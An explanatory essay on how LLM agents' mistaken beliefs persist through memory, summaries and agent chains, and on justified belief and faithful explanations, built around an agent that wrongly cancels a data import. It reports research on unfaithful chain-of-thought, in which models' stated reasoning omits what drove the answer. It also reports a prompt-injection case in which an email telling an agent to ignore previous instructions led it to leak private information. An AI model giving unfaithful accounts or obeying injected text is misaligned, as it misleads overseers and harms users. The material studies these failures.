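Rules of evidence and confidence are most useful against unsupported claims. They could have stopped the import agent from asserting D only if it had considered L, because scoring penalties and confidence thresholds don't supply missing explanations.

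The same rules can make false statements rarer but cannot eliminate them. A calibrated agent that asserts only what it is at least 90% sure of may still be wrong in up to one assertion in ten. An outage notice posted by mistake would mislead even an ideal reasoner. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but leaves more questions unanswered.

Invented actions need a different remedy, because a model may be very confident of a result it never obtained, and the result may even be correct. The scaffold records which tools ran, so it can reject any report of a call missing from that record. This check would not have caught the answers about Manchester, which came from a tool that had run. To catch those, the scaffold would also have to compare each call's inputs with what the user asked for.

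## Why errors persist in context and memory

A scaffold can reject a report of a tool call that never ran. But D was an inference from real results, and nothing in the import agent's loop checked it. Errors like this can remain after the evidence against them is gone, because later steps build on them.

### From a guess to an untested fact

In the morning session, the sentence "The service is down" entered the context, and the model used it as a premise for C. A model can treat its own earlier answer as evidence, as Gemma did in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

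A summary can then remove the agent's doubts. Suppose the model had written "The service is probably down, though I have tried only one account." When the scaffold compacts the context, the summary might keep only "Service down, cancel import". The omitted words recorded the agent's uncertainty and suggested how to resolve it, by trying another account. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss in agents that turn records of past tasks into general lessons. In ALFWorld, lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, and then misled the agent on chores that differed only in whether it had to clean the object first.

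Once the agent saves D to its notes file, the line looks just like a measurement. In the next session, the agent sees that line but not the timeouts, so it can't tell how weak the evidence for D was.

The last step is the hardest to undo because it stops the agent from getting new evidence. Suppose the notes still contain D the next morning, but the limit on the first account has reset overnight, so a single request would return the data. The agent reads that the service is down, sends no request and cancels the next import too. It will do the same every day until somebody edits the notes.

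The opposite error would correct itself, because an agent that wrongly believed the service was up would run the import and see it fail. Suppose that on 5% of the days when the agent sends requests, a brief fault leads it to save a false D. If it sends a request every morning regardless of its notes, it will be wrong on about 5% of days. If it stops sending requests once it has saved D, the probability that it is stuck with a false D after 30 days is

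1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The agent's inactivity can even look like evidence. After a cancelled import, the log has a day without data, which the agent may take in a later session as another sign of an outage. The gap has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a cancelled import brings no data whether or not the service is up. Even if someone deletes D from the notes, the agent may write it again when it summarises the log. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for this kind of loop, in which a stored rule shapes the agent's actions and the agent later derives the same rule from the records of those actions.

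### Persistence, recurrence and omission

A false claim can disappear from memory without the agent correcting it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) followed two false claims through the memory of an agent that rewrites a short summary after every step. Each summary depends on the previous one, the last action and the latest observation, so an error in one summary is part of the input to the next.

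The agent was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot. Its summary placed it in the bathroom and described the pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation contradicted both claims, but the agent corrected only the location. Over the following updates, the two claims showed three patterns:

| Pattern | In the kitchen | In the import example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: the false claim continues from one update to the next | The unknown substance stays in the summary despite repeated observations of an empty pot | D stays in the notes after the second account's success |
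| Recurrence: the false claim returns after a correction | The location becomes right, then wrong again | Someone corrects D, and a later session writes it again from the log |
| Omission: the claim disappears, but no correct claim replaces it | The claim about the pot becomes vague and then vanishes | D drops out of a shortened notes file |

Omitting the error would let the import agent try the service again. But the agent would still have no information about the request limit, so further timeouts could lead it to the same mistake. Choi and colleagues selected this single run after seeing it, so the run shows that the patterns occur but not how often.

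### Memories that later events make false

Often no observation contradicts a memory outright. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one outdated without mentioning it. In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The import contains both kinds, because the second account's success bears directly on D, and on C only through D.

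The researchers placed the two remarks among other conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in total, and asked three separate questions per scenario, 1,200 in all:

- *State resolution* asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for instance whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Premise resistance* takes the old fact for granted, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The system should reject the premise.
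- *Implicit policy adaptation* mentions neither remark but requires the new fact, for instance by asking for this week's commuting plan.

The table gives the share of questions each system passed, with direct conflicts before the slash and propagated ones after it.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
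| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually recognised a direct change when asked about it, but it failed most questions that took the old fact for granted.

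LightMem, an existing memory program, searches its stored entries when a new remark comes in. This search found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so both versions stayed in memory. When a later question assumed the old fact, LightMem failed 99% of the time even if it had retrieved the new evidence, so failing to find the new remark was not its main problem.

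CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, settles such conflicts when it saves new information. A model decides whether to keep each old entry that might be affected, mark it as outdated, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. The search for affected entries extends to related subjects, so new information about a leg injury can lead it to an old entry about commuting. CUPMEM then prevents outdated entries from being used as premises for answers. It was much better than Gemini at resisting false premises, but worse at making plans that fitted the new facts.

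Every scenario contains an outdated memory, so the scores don't measure how often CUPMEM would discard a valid one. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, a bicycle still needs maintenance while its owner's leg heals. In another example, a scorpion in a user's boot is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be travelling.

### Rewriting good memories into bad ones

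Frequently updating an agent's memory can make it perform worse even when all the new information is correct. Zhang and colleagues used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule from patterns on coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all of them without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved them all.

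Some decline was likely because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, perhaps partly by luck. In a larger test of ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first and tenth rounds.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, they changed what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory:

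| Method of updating | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that early mistakes influenced later lessons. But even separate lessons, which the model never edited, did worse than the original records, so the lessons had already lost some information when the model first wrote them.

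Stronger models also declined. When agents could manage their memory freely, GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no memory.

### When more memory brings back old errors

Wang and colleagues asked whether agents should store rules at all. They tested three models on household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. Agents that stored only records of past attempts succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average. Adding stored rules to those records reduced the average to 49.3%. Agents did best, at 59.9%, when they kept the records, wrote guidance for the current task when past results suggested it would help, and then discarded the guidance.

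Stored rules may have done worse partly because they took up room in the context that records could have used. In a closer comparison, agents used the same kind of temporary guidance but either saved it or discarded it. With Llama-4-Scout, the success rate on household tasks was 26.7% when the agent saved its guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, with rates of 92.7% when guidance was saved and 96.0% when it was discarded.

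These results are evidence that saved rules can do harm, but not that the same errors returned through the records. Wang and colleagues have only statistical associations between earlier and later rules to support the second claim. They also accept that discarding rules doesn't completely break the loop, because the agent keeps the records of what it did while following a bad rule.

A rule derived from a failure may be especially hard to correct. Some guidance in the study has the form "do NOT do X because Y", and an agent that obeys such a rule never observes what would have happened if it had done X.

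### Outdated notes and model size

Larger models are better at ignoring an outdated note, unless it looks current. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 on 150 scenarios in which the prompt contained both an authoritative current value and an outdated note. For example, a calendar entry gave Room B for a meeting and the note gave Room A. They then made the note look progressively more current. In a further experiment, they varied the note's date, position, source and label independently, testing all 16 combinations.

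| Model size (parameters) | Followed a plain outdated note | Followed the most current-looking note | Effect of a newer date | Effect of placing the note first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | +26 points | +22 points |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | +15 | −1 |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | +52 | −14 |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | +56 | −11 |

The larger models' reliance on dates makes some sense, because a newer report is often better evidence, but it becomes dangerous when the date is misleading. If a scaffold redates the whole notes file every evening, D will appear more recent than the afternoon's successful reply. Each note should therefore keep the date of the observation it is based on. Labels can also help, since marking the outdated text as notes removed the effect of the newer date in a follow-up test.

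Hu and Ramachandran also report that all four models followed the outdated note in 92% to 100% of cases when the prompt contained no current value. They call this over-trust, but following the only available information can be reasonable if nothing suggests it is outdated.

### Passing an error along a chain of agents

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that an early mistake in a chain of agents usually faded rather than grew. The researchers ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as DNA and black holes. Every agent received the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each for hallucination from 0 to 1, by comparing it with reference facts and asking a model to judge it.

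The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. As claims passed from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened the claim, and only 7.3% made a hallucination worse. But in 15.2%, the next agent deleted the claim or "overcorrected" it, meaning it spoiled or removed something true. This helps explain why factual accuracy also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

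The order of the models may account for much of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's exactly matches the average for third agents, so it seems that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. The scores could have fallen because the later models hallucinate less, even if they didn't correct earlier answers. In a separate comparison, a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single answer. This suggests that revision helps, but less than it appears to in the chains.

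The paper also describes a chain with a simple equation. If *h*ᵢ is the hallucination score of agent *i*, then, leaving out random variation,

*h*ᵢ = α*h*ᵢ₋₁ + δ.

Here α is the share of the previous score that carries over, and δ is the amount the original question adds, for instance because it is ambiguous. If α is between 0 and 1, the score approaches δ / (1 − α). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a score of 0.42 becomes 0.31, then 0.255, and approaches 0.2. Adding more agents can't bring it below 0.2. If α is above 1, errors grow at each step.

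α stays low when the next agent can check the claim. A model can use its training to correct a mistake about DNA, but it has learned nothing about this supplier's service today, so an agent that receives only D has no basis for rejecting it. An agent that also receives the connection log can at least notice that all three timeouts came from one account. The import agent's sessions form a chain in which training can't correct the error, and the notes file passed on D without the log.

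### Justified stability and inertia

An agent should not drop a belief at every contrary signal. Suppose an agent monitors a service that is up 99% of the time. Requests time out 90% of the time when the service is down and 5% of the time when it is up. A timeout is therefore 18 times as likely during an outage, so one timeout lowers the odds that the service is up from 99:1 to 5.5:1, or a probability of about 85%. The agent should still believe that the service is up. A second, independent timeout lowers the probability to about 23%, and the agent should then change its mind. An agent that changed its mind after a single timeout would raise about five false alarms for every hundred requests to a working service.

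Old information can also be an agent's only record of what it has done. Choi and colleagues point out that the latest observation often doesn't show whether the agent has already completed a necessary step. If the agent forgets that it has, it may repeat the step or wrongly assume that it still has to be done. AGM theory's principle of minimal change also favours keeping whatever the new information doesn't affect.

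Wang and colleagues tested how quickly an agent should discount old results when choosing how to use its records. Each result lost a set percentage of its weight with every later entry in the agent's log of results. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the success rate on household tasks was 88.7% with no discount, 96.0% with a discount of 0.2% per entry, 87.3% with 1%, and 90.0% with 2%. This pattern is too irregular to identify a best rate.

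A belief is stable for good reasons if its support comes from observations that would have been less likely had it been false, and if the agent would give it up when strong evidence goes against it. Copies of the belief, conclusions drawn from it and gaps it caused in a log don't count as support. Researchers can test whether an agent would give up a belief by reversing the evidence, as Zhang and Li did with gene data. If the belief stays the same and the agent has no good reason to distrust the new data, the belief isn't responsive to evidence.

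But an agent that avoids all contrary evidence will never face that test, so it also has to keep looking for such evidence. Suppose a completed import is worth 10 and one request from the second account costs 0.01. Even if the agent's credence in D is 99.5%, the request has a 0.5% chance of revealing that the import can run, so sending it is worth about 0.05, five times its cost. If the agent sends the request every morning and it fails, the agent has fresh grounds for keeping D, whereas after a week without requests it would still have only the three timeouts from the first morning.

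## Justified conclusions and truthful explanations

An agent that tests D every morning is in a better position than one that relies on an old note, even when both are right. Philosophers call the first agent's belief justified, but they disagree about what justification requires.

### Reliable processes and fitting evidence

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) tries to explain why people ordinarily regard some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, rather than propose stricter standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his answer, known as process reliabilism, as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Reliable processes produce mostly true beliefs. They include seeing something in good light, but not wishful thinking. Processes that start from other beliefs, such as memory and inference, only need to produce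 mostly true beliefs when the beliefs they start from are true.

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) instead argue that justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. The justified attitude towards a claim is the one that fits the evidence the believer has. If that evidence is evenly balanced, the believer should suspend judgement.

On this view, the import agent was not justified in believing D in the morning, because three timeouts from one account fitted L just as well. Reliabilism gives no clear verdict until someone specifies the process that produced the belief. Suppose the agent is right in 90% of what it writes, 70% of its diagnoses of failed imports, and 27% of the cases where it infers an outage from timeouts on a single account. All three descriptions apply to what it did that morning. This is the generality problem. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist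 Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) examines it as one of three main difficulties for Goldman's theory.

Evidentialists face a different difficulty, which is determining what evidence an agent has. For Feldman and Conee, this depends on the believer's mental life. For other philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, it depends on what the believer can access by reflection. It is unclear how either idea applies to a system with a context, a notes file and a log. If only the context counts, the evening instance had the line "The service is down" and no evidence against it. An agent's own notes are usually decent evidence, so believing D may have fitted the evening's evidence although it had not fitted the morning's. The agent would then have gained a justification by losing track of how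 weak its grounds were. A reliabilist can avoid this result, because reading a note leads to truth only if the note was already true. An evidentialist can avoid it by counting the log as part of the agent's evidence.

### Right without reasons, with idle reasons and by luck

Suppose an agent labels each failed import "outage" or "limit" and is right 95% of the time, but cannot give a reason for any label. A reliabilist would count its conclusions as justified, but an evidentialist would do so only if the agent had some evidence for them, such as a record of its past successes. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a reliable clairvoyant. Rabinowitz notes that people tend to deny that such a person's beliefs are justified, which suggests that reliability is not enough. The company that uses the agent can be justified in accepting its labels either way, because it can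 keep the record itself. But without reasons for the labels, the company can't tell when a case is unlike those in the record.

An agent can also cite a good reason that made no difference to its conclusion. Suppose its standing instructions tell it to assume that suppliers' services are up. In the afternoon it concludes that the service is up and cites the second account's successful request, but it would have reached the same conclusion if the request had failed. Its belief fits its evidence, so it meets the evidentialist condition as stated, but it does not hold the belief because of that evidence. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes two views of what connects a belief to its evidence. Causal theories require the belief to result from the reasons, so this agent fails. Doxastic theories instead require a further belief about how the evidence bears on the original belief. An agent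 that sincerely endorsed its own explanation might then pass, even if it had composed the explanation after reaching its conclusion.

A reliabilist evaluates the process that actually produced the belief, which was assuming that the service is up. If services are up 99% of the time, that assumption is right 99% of the time, but an agent relying on it would never detect an outage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, over all uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations close to the actual one. The assumption is globally reliable, but it is not locally reliable when an outage is a real possibility, as it was that day.

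In a different kind of case, a justified conclusion is true only by luck. Suppose the supplier posts an outage notice by mistake, and the agent reads it just after its own requests have timed out. The agent now has good grounds for D, and deduces that tomorrow's import from the first account will fail. The import will fail, but only because the account is over its limit.

The example has the same structure as the first case in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier's argument against the traditional definition of knowledge. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get it, and he too happens to have ten coins. Gettier assumed that a justified belief can be false, and that a belief deduced from a justified belief is also justified.

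Reliabilists and evidentialists can both accept that the agent's prediction is justified, but few people would call it knowledge. A test that scores only the prediction would give the agent full marks, yet the agent would then make the mistake of waiting for the notice to disappear and trying again from an account that is still over its limit.

### The process behind a scientific result

Ríos-García and colleagues use the idea of justification in an argument about agents that do scientific research. With its unstated step added, it runs:

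1. The process that leads to a result determines whether the resulting knowledge is justified.
2. LLM-based agents often ignore evidence, leave hypotheses untested and fail to revise beliefs.
3. A process with these faults does not justify its results.
4. So the process by which such agents reach their results does not justify those results.

Reliabilism supports the first premise, but it judges a process by how often it leads to truth rather than by how closely it resembles good scientific method. A reliabilist would have to count many of the best agents' results on guided procedures as justified, even though agents often left evidence unused in those tasks. A reliabilist would also have to count the results on identifying ions and working out molecules from spectra as unjustified, because the probability that an agent would succeed on every attempt fell below 5% within six attempts. If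 each attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was at most about 60%.

The second premise depends on the labelled trajectories, in which some apparent faults were harmless. It also depends on three models, the newest from September 2025, so it may not hold for the strongest agents a year later.

In support of the third premise, Ríos-García and colleagues point out that if an agent gets an answer right while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on new problems. That is a good reason for a user to be cautious, but it doesn't show that the agent is unreliable. A reliabilist can hold that a reliable process justifies beliefs even before anyone has measured its reliability. An evidentialist has a better argument for the third premise, which is that a conclusion an agent reached without using its evidence is not based on that evidence.

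Even if the argument succeeds, an independent check may justify the result. Scientists get hypotheses from analogies and lucky guesses, and others accept them because they survive tests. In the resistor task, anyone can calculate the resistances that a proposed network would produce and compare them with the measurements. That comparison doesn't depend on how the agent thought of the network. This is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which is only that the original process doesn't supply the justification.

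But a check does not make the original process irrelevant. Suppose a check passes every right proposal and 1% of wrong ones, and an agent makes 1,000 proposals:

| Right proposals | Wrong proposals that pass | Share of passing proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 1 | about 10 | 9% |

If nearly all of the agent's proposals are wrong, most of those that pass this fairly strict check are wrong too. A second check with the same error rate would raise the share of passing proposals that are correct from 9% to 91%, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. A check must also test the claim itself. For example, two different resistor networks can match all the measurements made so far, so a match doesn't establish which network is present.

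Ríos-García and colleagues say that peer review, replication and the risk of reputational damage constrain human scientists but not agents. An agent has no career to protect, but people can review and replicate its results as they would a human scientist's. They may not have time to do so for everything that agents produce.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

People who cannot check a result often ask the agent for its reasons, and the agent's explanation then reports its justification for the conclusion. An explanation is plausible if the reasons it gives would support the conclusion, and faithful if those reasons actually produced it. The agent that assumed the service was up gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation. If the import agent had written in the evening, "I am cancelling because my notes say so", its explanation would have been faithful and would have revealed a poor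 reason.

A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible from the text alone, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing something, such as the prompt, and seeing whether the answer changes. In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right one was always "(A)". Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their step-by-step arguments for it rarely mentioned the pattern.

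In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead changed the reasoning, by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after half its reasoning, the other half was probably not needed to produce it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. Both experiments used older models, but the problem remains, and OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reasoning text that is harder to rely on.

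### Between the reasoning and the conclusion

An agent's explanation can fail because the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning or because the action doesn't match the conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured these two failures separately in simulated poker games.

To compare conclusions with actions, one first has to find the conclusion. Wang's simpler program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one. This often picked out an option that the model had mentioned only in passing. When the model instead had to write its decision on a labelled line, nearly all the mismatches disappeared:

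| Model | Mismatch, conclusion taken from prose | Mismatch, conclusion on a labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable cases | 1.4% |

The low rates are less surprising than they look, because the labelled line comes just before the action, so the model mostly has to repeat a word it has just written. Still, they suggest that earlier reports of agents saying one thing and doing another may partly reflect errors in reading the text.

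To study the step from reasoning to conclusion, Wang had models write down two estimates and a rule before each decision. Equity is the chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by what the pot will contain once the player has paid. If the pot holds 15 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10 / 25 = 0.40. The rule was:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds;
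- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above them;
- otherwise call, which means paying to stay in.

A simulation supplied the true equity and therefore the right action under the rule. Haiku departed from it in 38% of decisions. Wang sorted the errors that could be interpreted into three groups:

| Source of the error | Haiku | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| The equity estimate was far off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
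| The decision did not follow from the model's own numbers and rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| The case was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one poker hand, Haiku wrote down an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the rule, which together require a raise, but it called and added that the hand was only of marginal strength. Of its 218 errors of this kind, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

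Wang treats the caution as a bias that overrides the model's reasoning, but part of the pattern comes from the rule. Raising is the boldest action available, so any mistake the model makes when the rule requires a raise must be a cautious one. The rule is also crude, and a good player would not always follow it. The prompt dictated the rule and told the model to copy it out. The remark about marginal strength, rather than the rule, may therefore have been the faithful part of the explanation.

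These tests show whether a conclusion follows from the stated reasons, not whether the reasons produced it. An agent that settles on an action first and then writes a valid argument for it would pass. This is a real possibility, because choices in the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

### Tracing an action to earlier text

Instead of asking the agent why it acted, one can measure which parts of its context made the action likely. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this in two stages. They first replay the trajectory one part at a time, and after each part calculate the probability that the model assigns to the action it eventually took. The gain from a part is

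gain = ln P(action | text up to and including the part) − ln P(action | text before it).

Suppose the import agent's probability of cancelling is 2% after its instructions, 60% after the scaffold loads the notes, and 90% after the model writes out its reasoning. The gain from the notes is ln(60/2) = 3.4 and the gain from the reasoning is only ln(90/60) = 0.4, so the notes account for most of the total gain, whatever the reasoning contains.

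The second stage scores each sentence in an influential part. It adds how much the action's log-probability falls without the sentence to how close the sentence alone comes to restoring it. The sum simplifies to

score = ln P(action | sentence alone) − ln P(action | everything except the sentence).

If the chance of cancelling is 30% with C alone and 5% without C, C scores ln(30/5) = 1.8. If the chance is 6% with D alone and 50% without D, D scores ln(6/50) = −2.1. The agent cancelled because the notes contained an instruction to cancel, and deleting only D would have changed little.

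Qian and colleagues applied the method to eight trajectories they had constructed with Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, an agent leaked private information, and the method identified the sentence in an email that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

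Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had chosen. The method's top sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for a method that only removes sentences one at a time. With so few trajectories, a couple of cases may account for the difference. More fundamentally, the five people chose causes they found plausible, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the method is faithful. The researchers had avoided relying on the agent's own account because it might not be faithful.

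The method can also miss causes. If two lines in the notes would each be enough to make the agent cancel, removing only one of them changes nothing. If the model would have cancelled anyway because of its training, no sentence is responsible. Using the method requires access to the model's probabilities.

A less demanding approach is to compare what the agent wrote with the log of what happened. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, recommend linking each stated intention to the resulting tool call, its output and any change in the agent's memory, and pointing out the discrepancies. They had GPT-5 review the records of an agent handling 50 airline customer-service tasks, without telling it which runs had succeeded. Of the runs in which GPT-5 found that the agent had lost track of the situation, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 73.5% of the rest. This is a correlation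 in a small sample, and the paper's tables imply different numbers of failed runs (22 and 19). Checking an explanation against the log can reveal false statements, but it cannot confirm that a true statement was the agent's reason for acting.

### Auditing the reasons before acting

All these methods examine an action after the fact. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, propose SAVER, in which the agent examines its reasoning before it acts or saves anything:

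1. The model writes four candidate lines of reasoning under different instructions, such as to start from the evidence or from the assumptions.
2. A selection rule picks two that are sound enough and differ in structure.
3. An auditor, which is the same model with another prompt, looks for six faults: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circularity, contradictions and overgeneralisation. For each fault it names the step and a condition that a correction must meet.
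4. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and the audit repeats for up to ten rounds.

Such an audit of the import might find the missing assumption that the timeouts were unrelated to the account that sent the requests. The agent would then have had a reason to try the second account before it saved D.

On HotpotQA, with Llama-3.1-8B, 81% of SAVER's final reasoning texts had no detected fault, compared with 25% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 37% for a debate between several instances of the model. This comparison favors SAVER because the same kind of audit produced both its corrections and the scores. Auditing did not make SAVER's answers more accurate, with 43.7% exactly right with the audit and 43.8% without it.

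Yuan and colleagues call the improved reasoning "faithful", but they mean that the available evidence supports each step, which is closer to plausibility. If the model rewrites a faulty step and keeps its answer, the text becomes a better argument for the answer but may be a less accurate account of how the model reached it. If the repaired text then determines the answer, the audit has improved the agent's actual reasons. Showing which happened would take an experiment like Lanham's on the repaired steps.

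### Reading an explanation from stored beliefs

A program can compute a BDI agent's explanations from the structures that produced its actions, so the agent doesn't have to compose them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor and requires a staff card, coffee from Ann's office is better but available only if she is in, and coffee from a shop is good but expensive. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

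When asked why the agent fetched its card, the program looks up goals, beliefs and preferences. The goals are those the action served, here getting kitchen coffee. The beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative: the agent had a card, a card was available, and Ann was not in her office. The preferences concern alternatives that were open but not chosen: the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program omits whatever the two options have in common, leaving only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

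The goals and beliefs in such an explanation are faithful by construction if the program reads the same conditions that controlled the choice. The preferences are less informative. In the basic version, if the agent chose kitchen coffee when shop coffee was available, the program infers that the agent preferred kitchen coffee.

Faithful explanations do not always increase trust. Winikoff showed 104 people the actions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got no explanation. Since the systems were trustworthy, Winikoff suspects that the full explanations lowered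 confidence because they were too long or complex. If an agent is making a mistake, losing confidence in it would be the right response.

A BDI version of the import agent would have explained the cancellation by citing its belief that the service was down. Anyone who knew that the second account had succeeded could then have corrected that belief. But the explanation would not have included why the agent held the belief, because the program that generates explanations reads the agent's goals, plans and beliefs, which do not include its grounds for those beliefs.

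## Disagreement among several agents

An agent's grounds for a belief matter even more when another agent disagrees. Suppose two agents investigate the failed import. One has seen only the three timeouts from the first account and concludes D. The other has received data through the second account and concludes L. Engineers often have such agents vote or debate, but whether that helps depends on why they disagree.

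### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational agents cannot knowingly have different credences in the same claim. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, examines whether these conditions hold for language models. There are three:

1. The agents have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had no evidence.
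2. Each agent updates on its own evidence by Bayes' rule.
3. Their resulting credences are common knowledge. Each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

In the proof, each agent divides the possible situations into cells and learns from its evidence which cell contains the real situation. Let C be the smallest set of situations that is common knowledge between the agents. C is made up of whole cells of the first agent. That agent's credence in the claim, *q*₁, is common knowledge, so it is the same in all of these cells. The probability of the claim given C is an average over the cells, so it is *q*₁. The same argument for the second agent gives *q*₂. Both agents start from the same prior, so these probabilities are equal and *q*₁ = *q*₂.

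The import shows how agents could reach such an agreement. Suppose both start with odds of 1 to 4 for D, and both accept the earlier likelihood ratios of 1.5 for each timeout and 1/18 for the second account's success. The first agent, with three timeouts, has a credence of 46%. The second, with only the success, has odds of 0.25 / 18, or a credence of 1.4%. When the first agent announces 46%, the second can work out that the first agent's evidence multiplied the odds by about 3.4. It applies the same factor to its own odds:

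0.25 × 3.4 / 18 = 0.047, which is a probability of 4.5%.

The first agent can do the same with the announcement of 1.4%. Both now have a credence of 4.5%, although neither has seen the other's log.

Actual models only partly meet the three conditions. Two copies of one model come close to having a common prior because they have the same weights. Different models do not, even if their training data overlap. Konigsberg points out that the same data can produce different weights, and the weights function as the prior.

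The second condition fails more clearly, because models update too little in some situations and too much in others, and rewording a question can change their answer.

A scaffold can copy every agent's answer into every other agent's context, but this may not make the agents' credences common knowledge. An answer such as "The service is down" doesn't include a credence, and answers often take this form. When an agent does state a percentage, it may change from run to run. If two agents still disagree after this exchange, they may have different evidence, or one of them may have reasoned badly.

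### Agreement without accuracy

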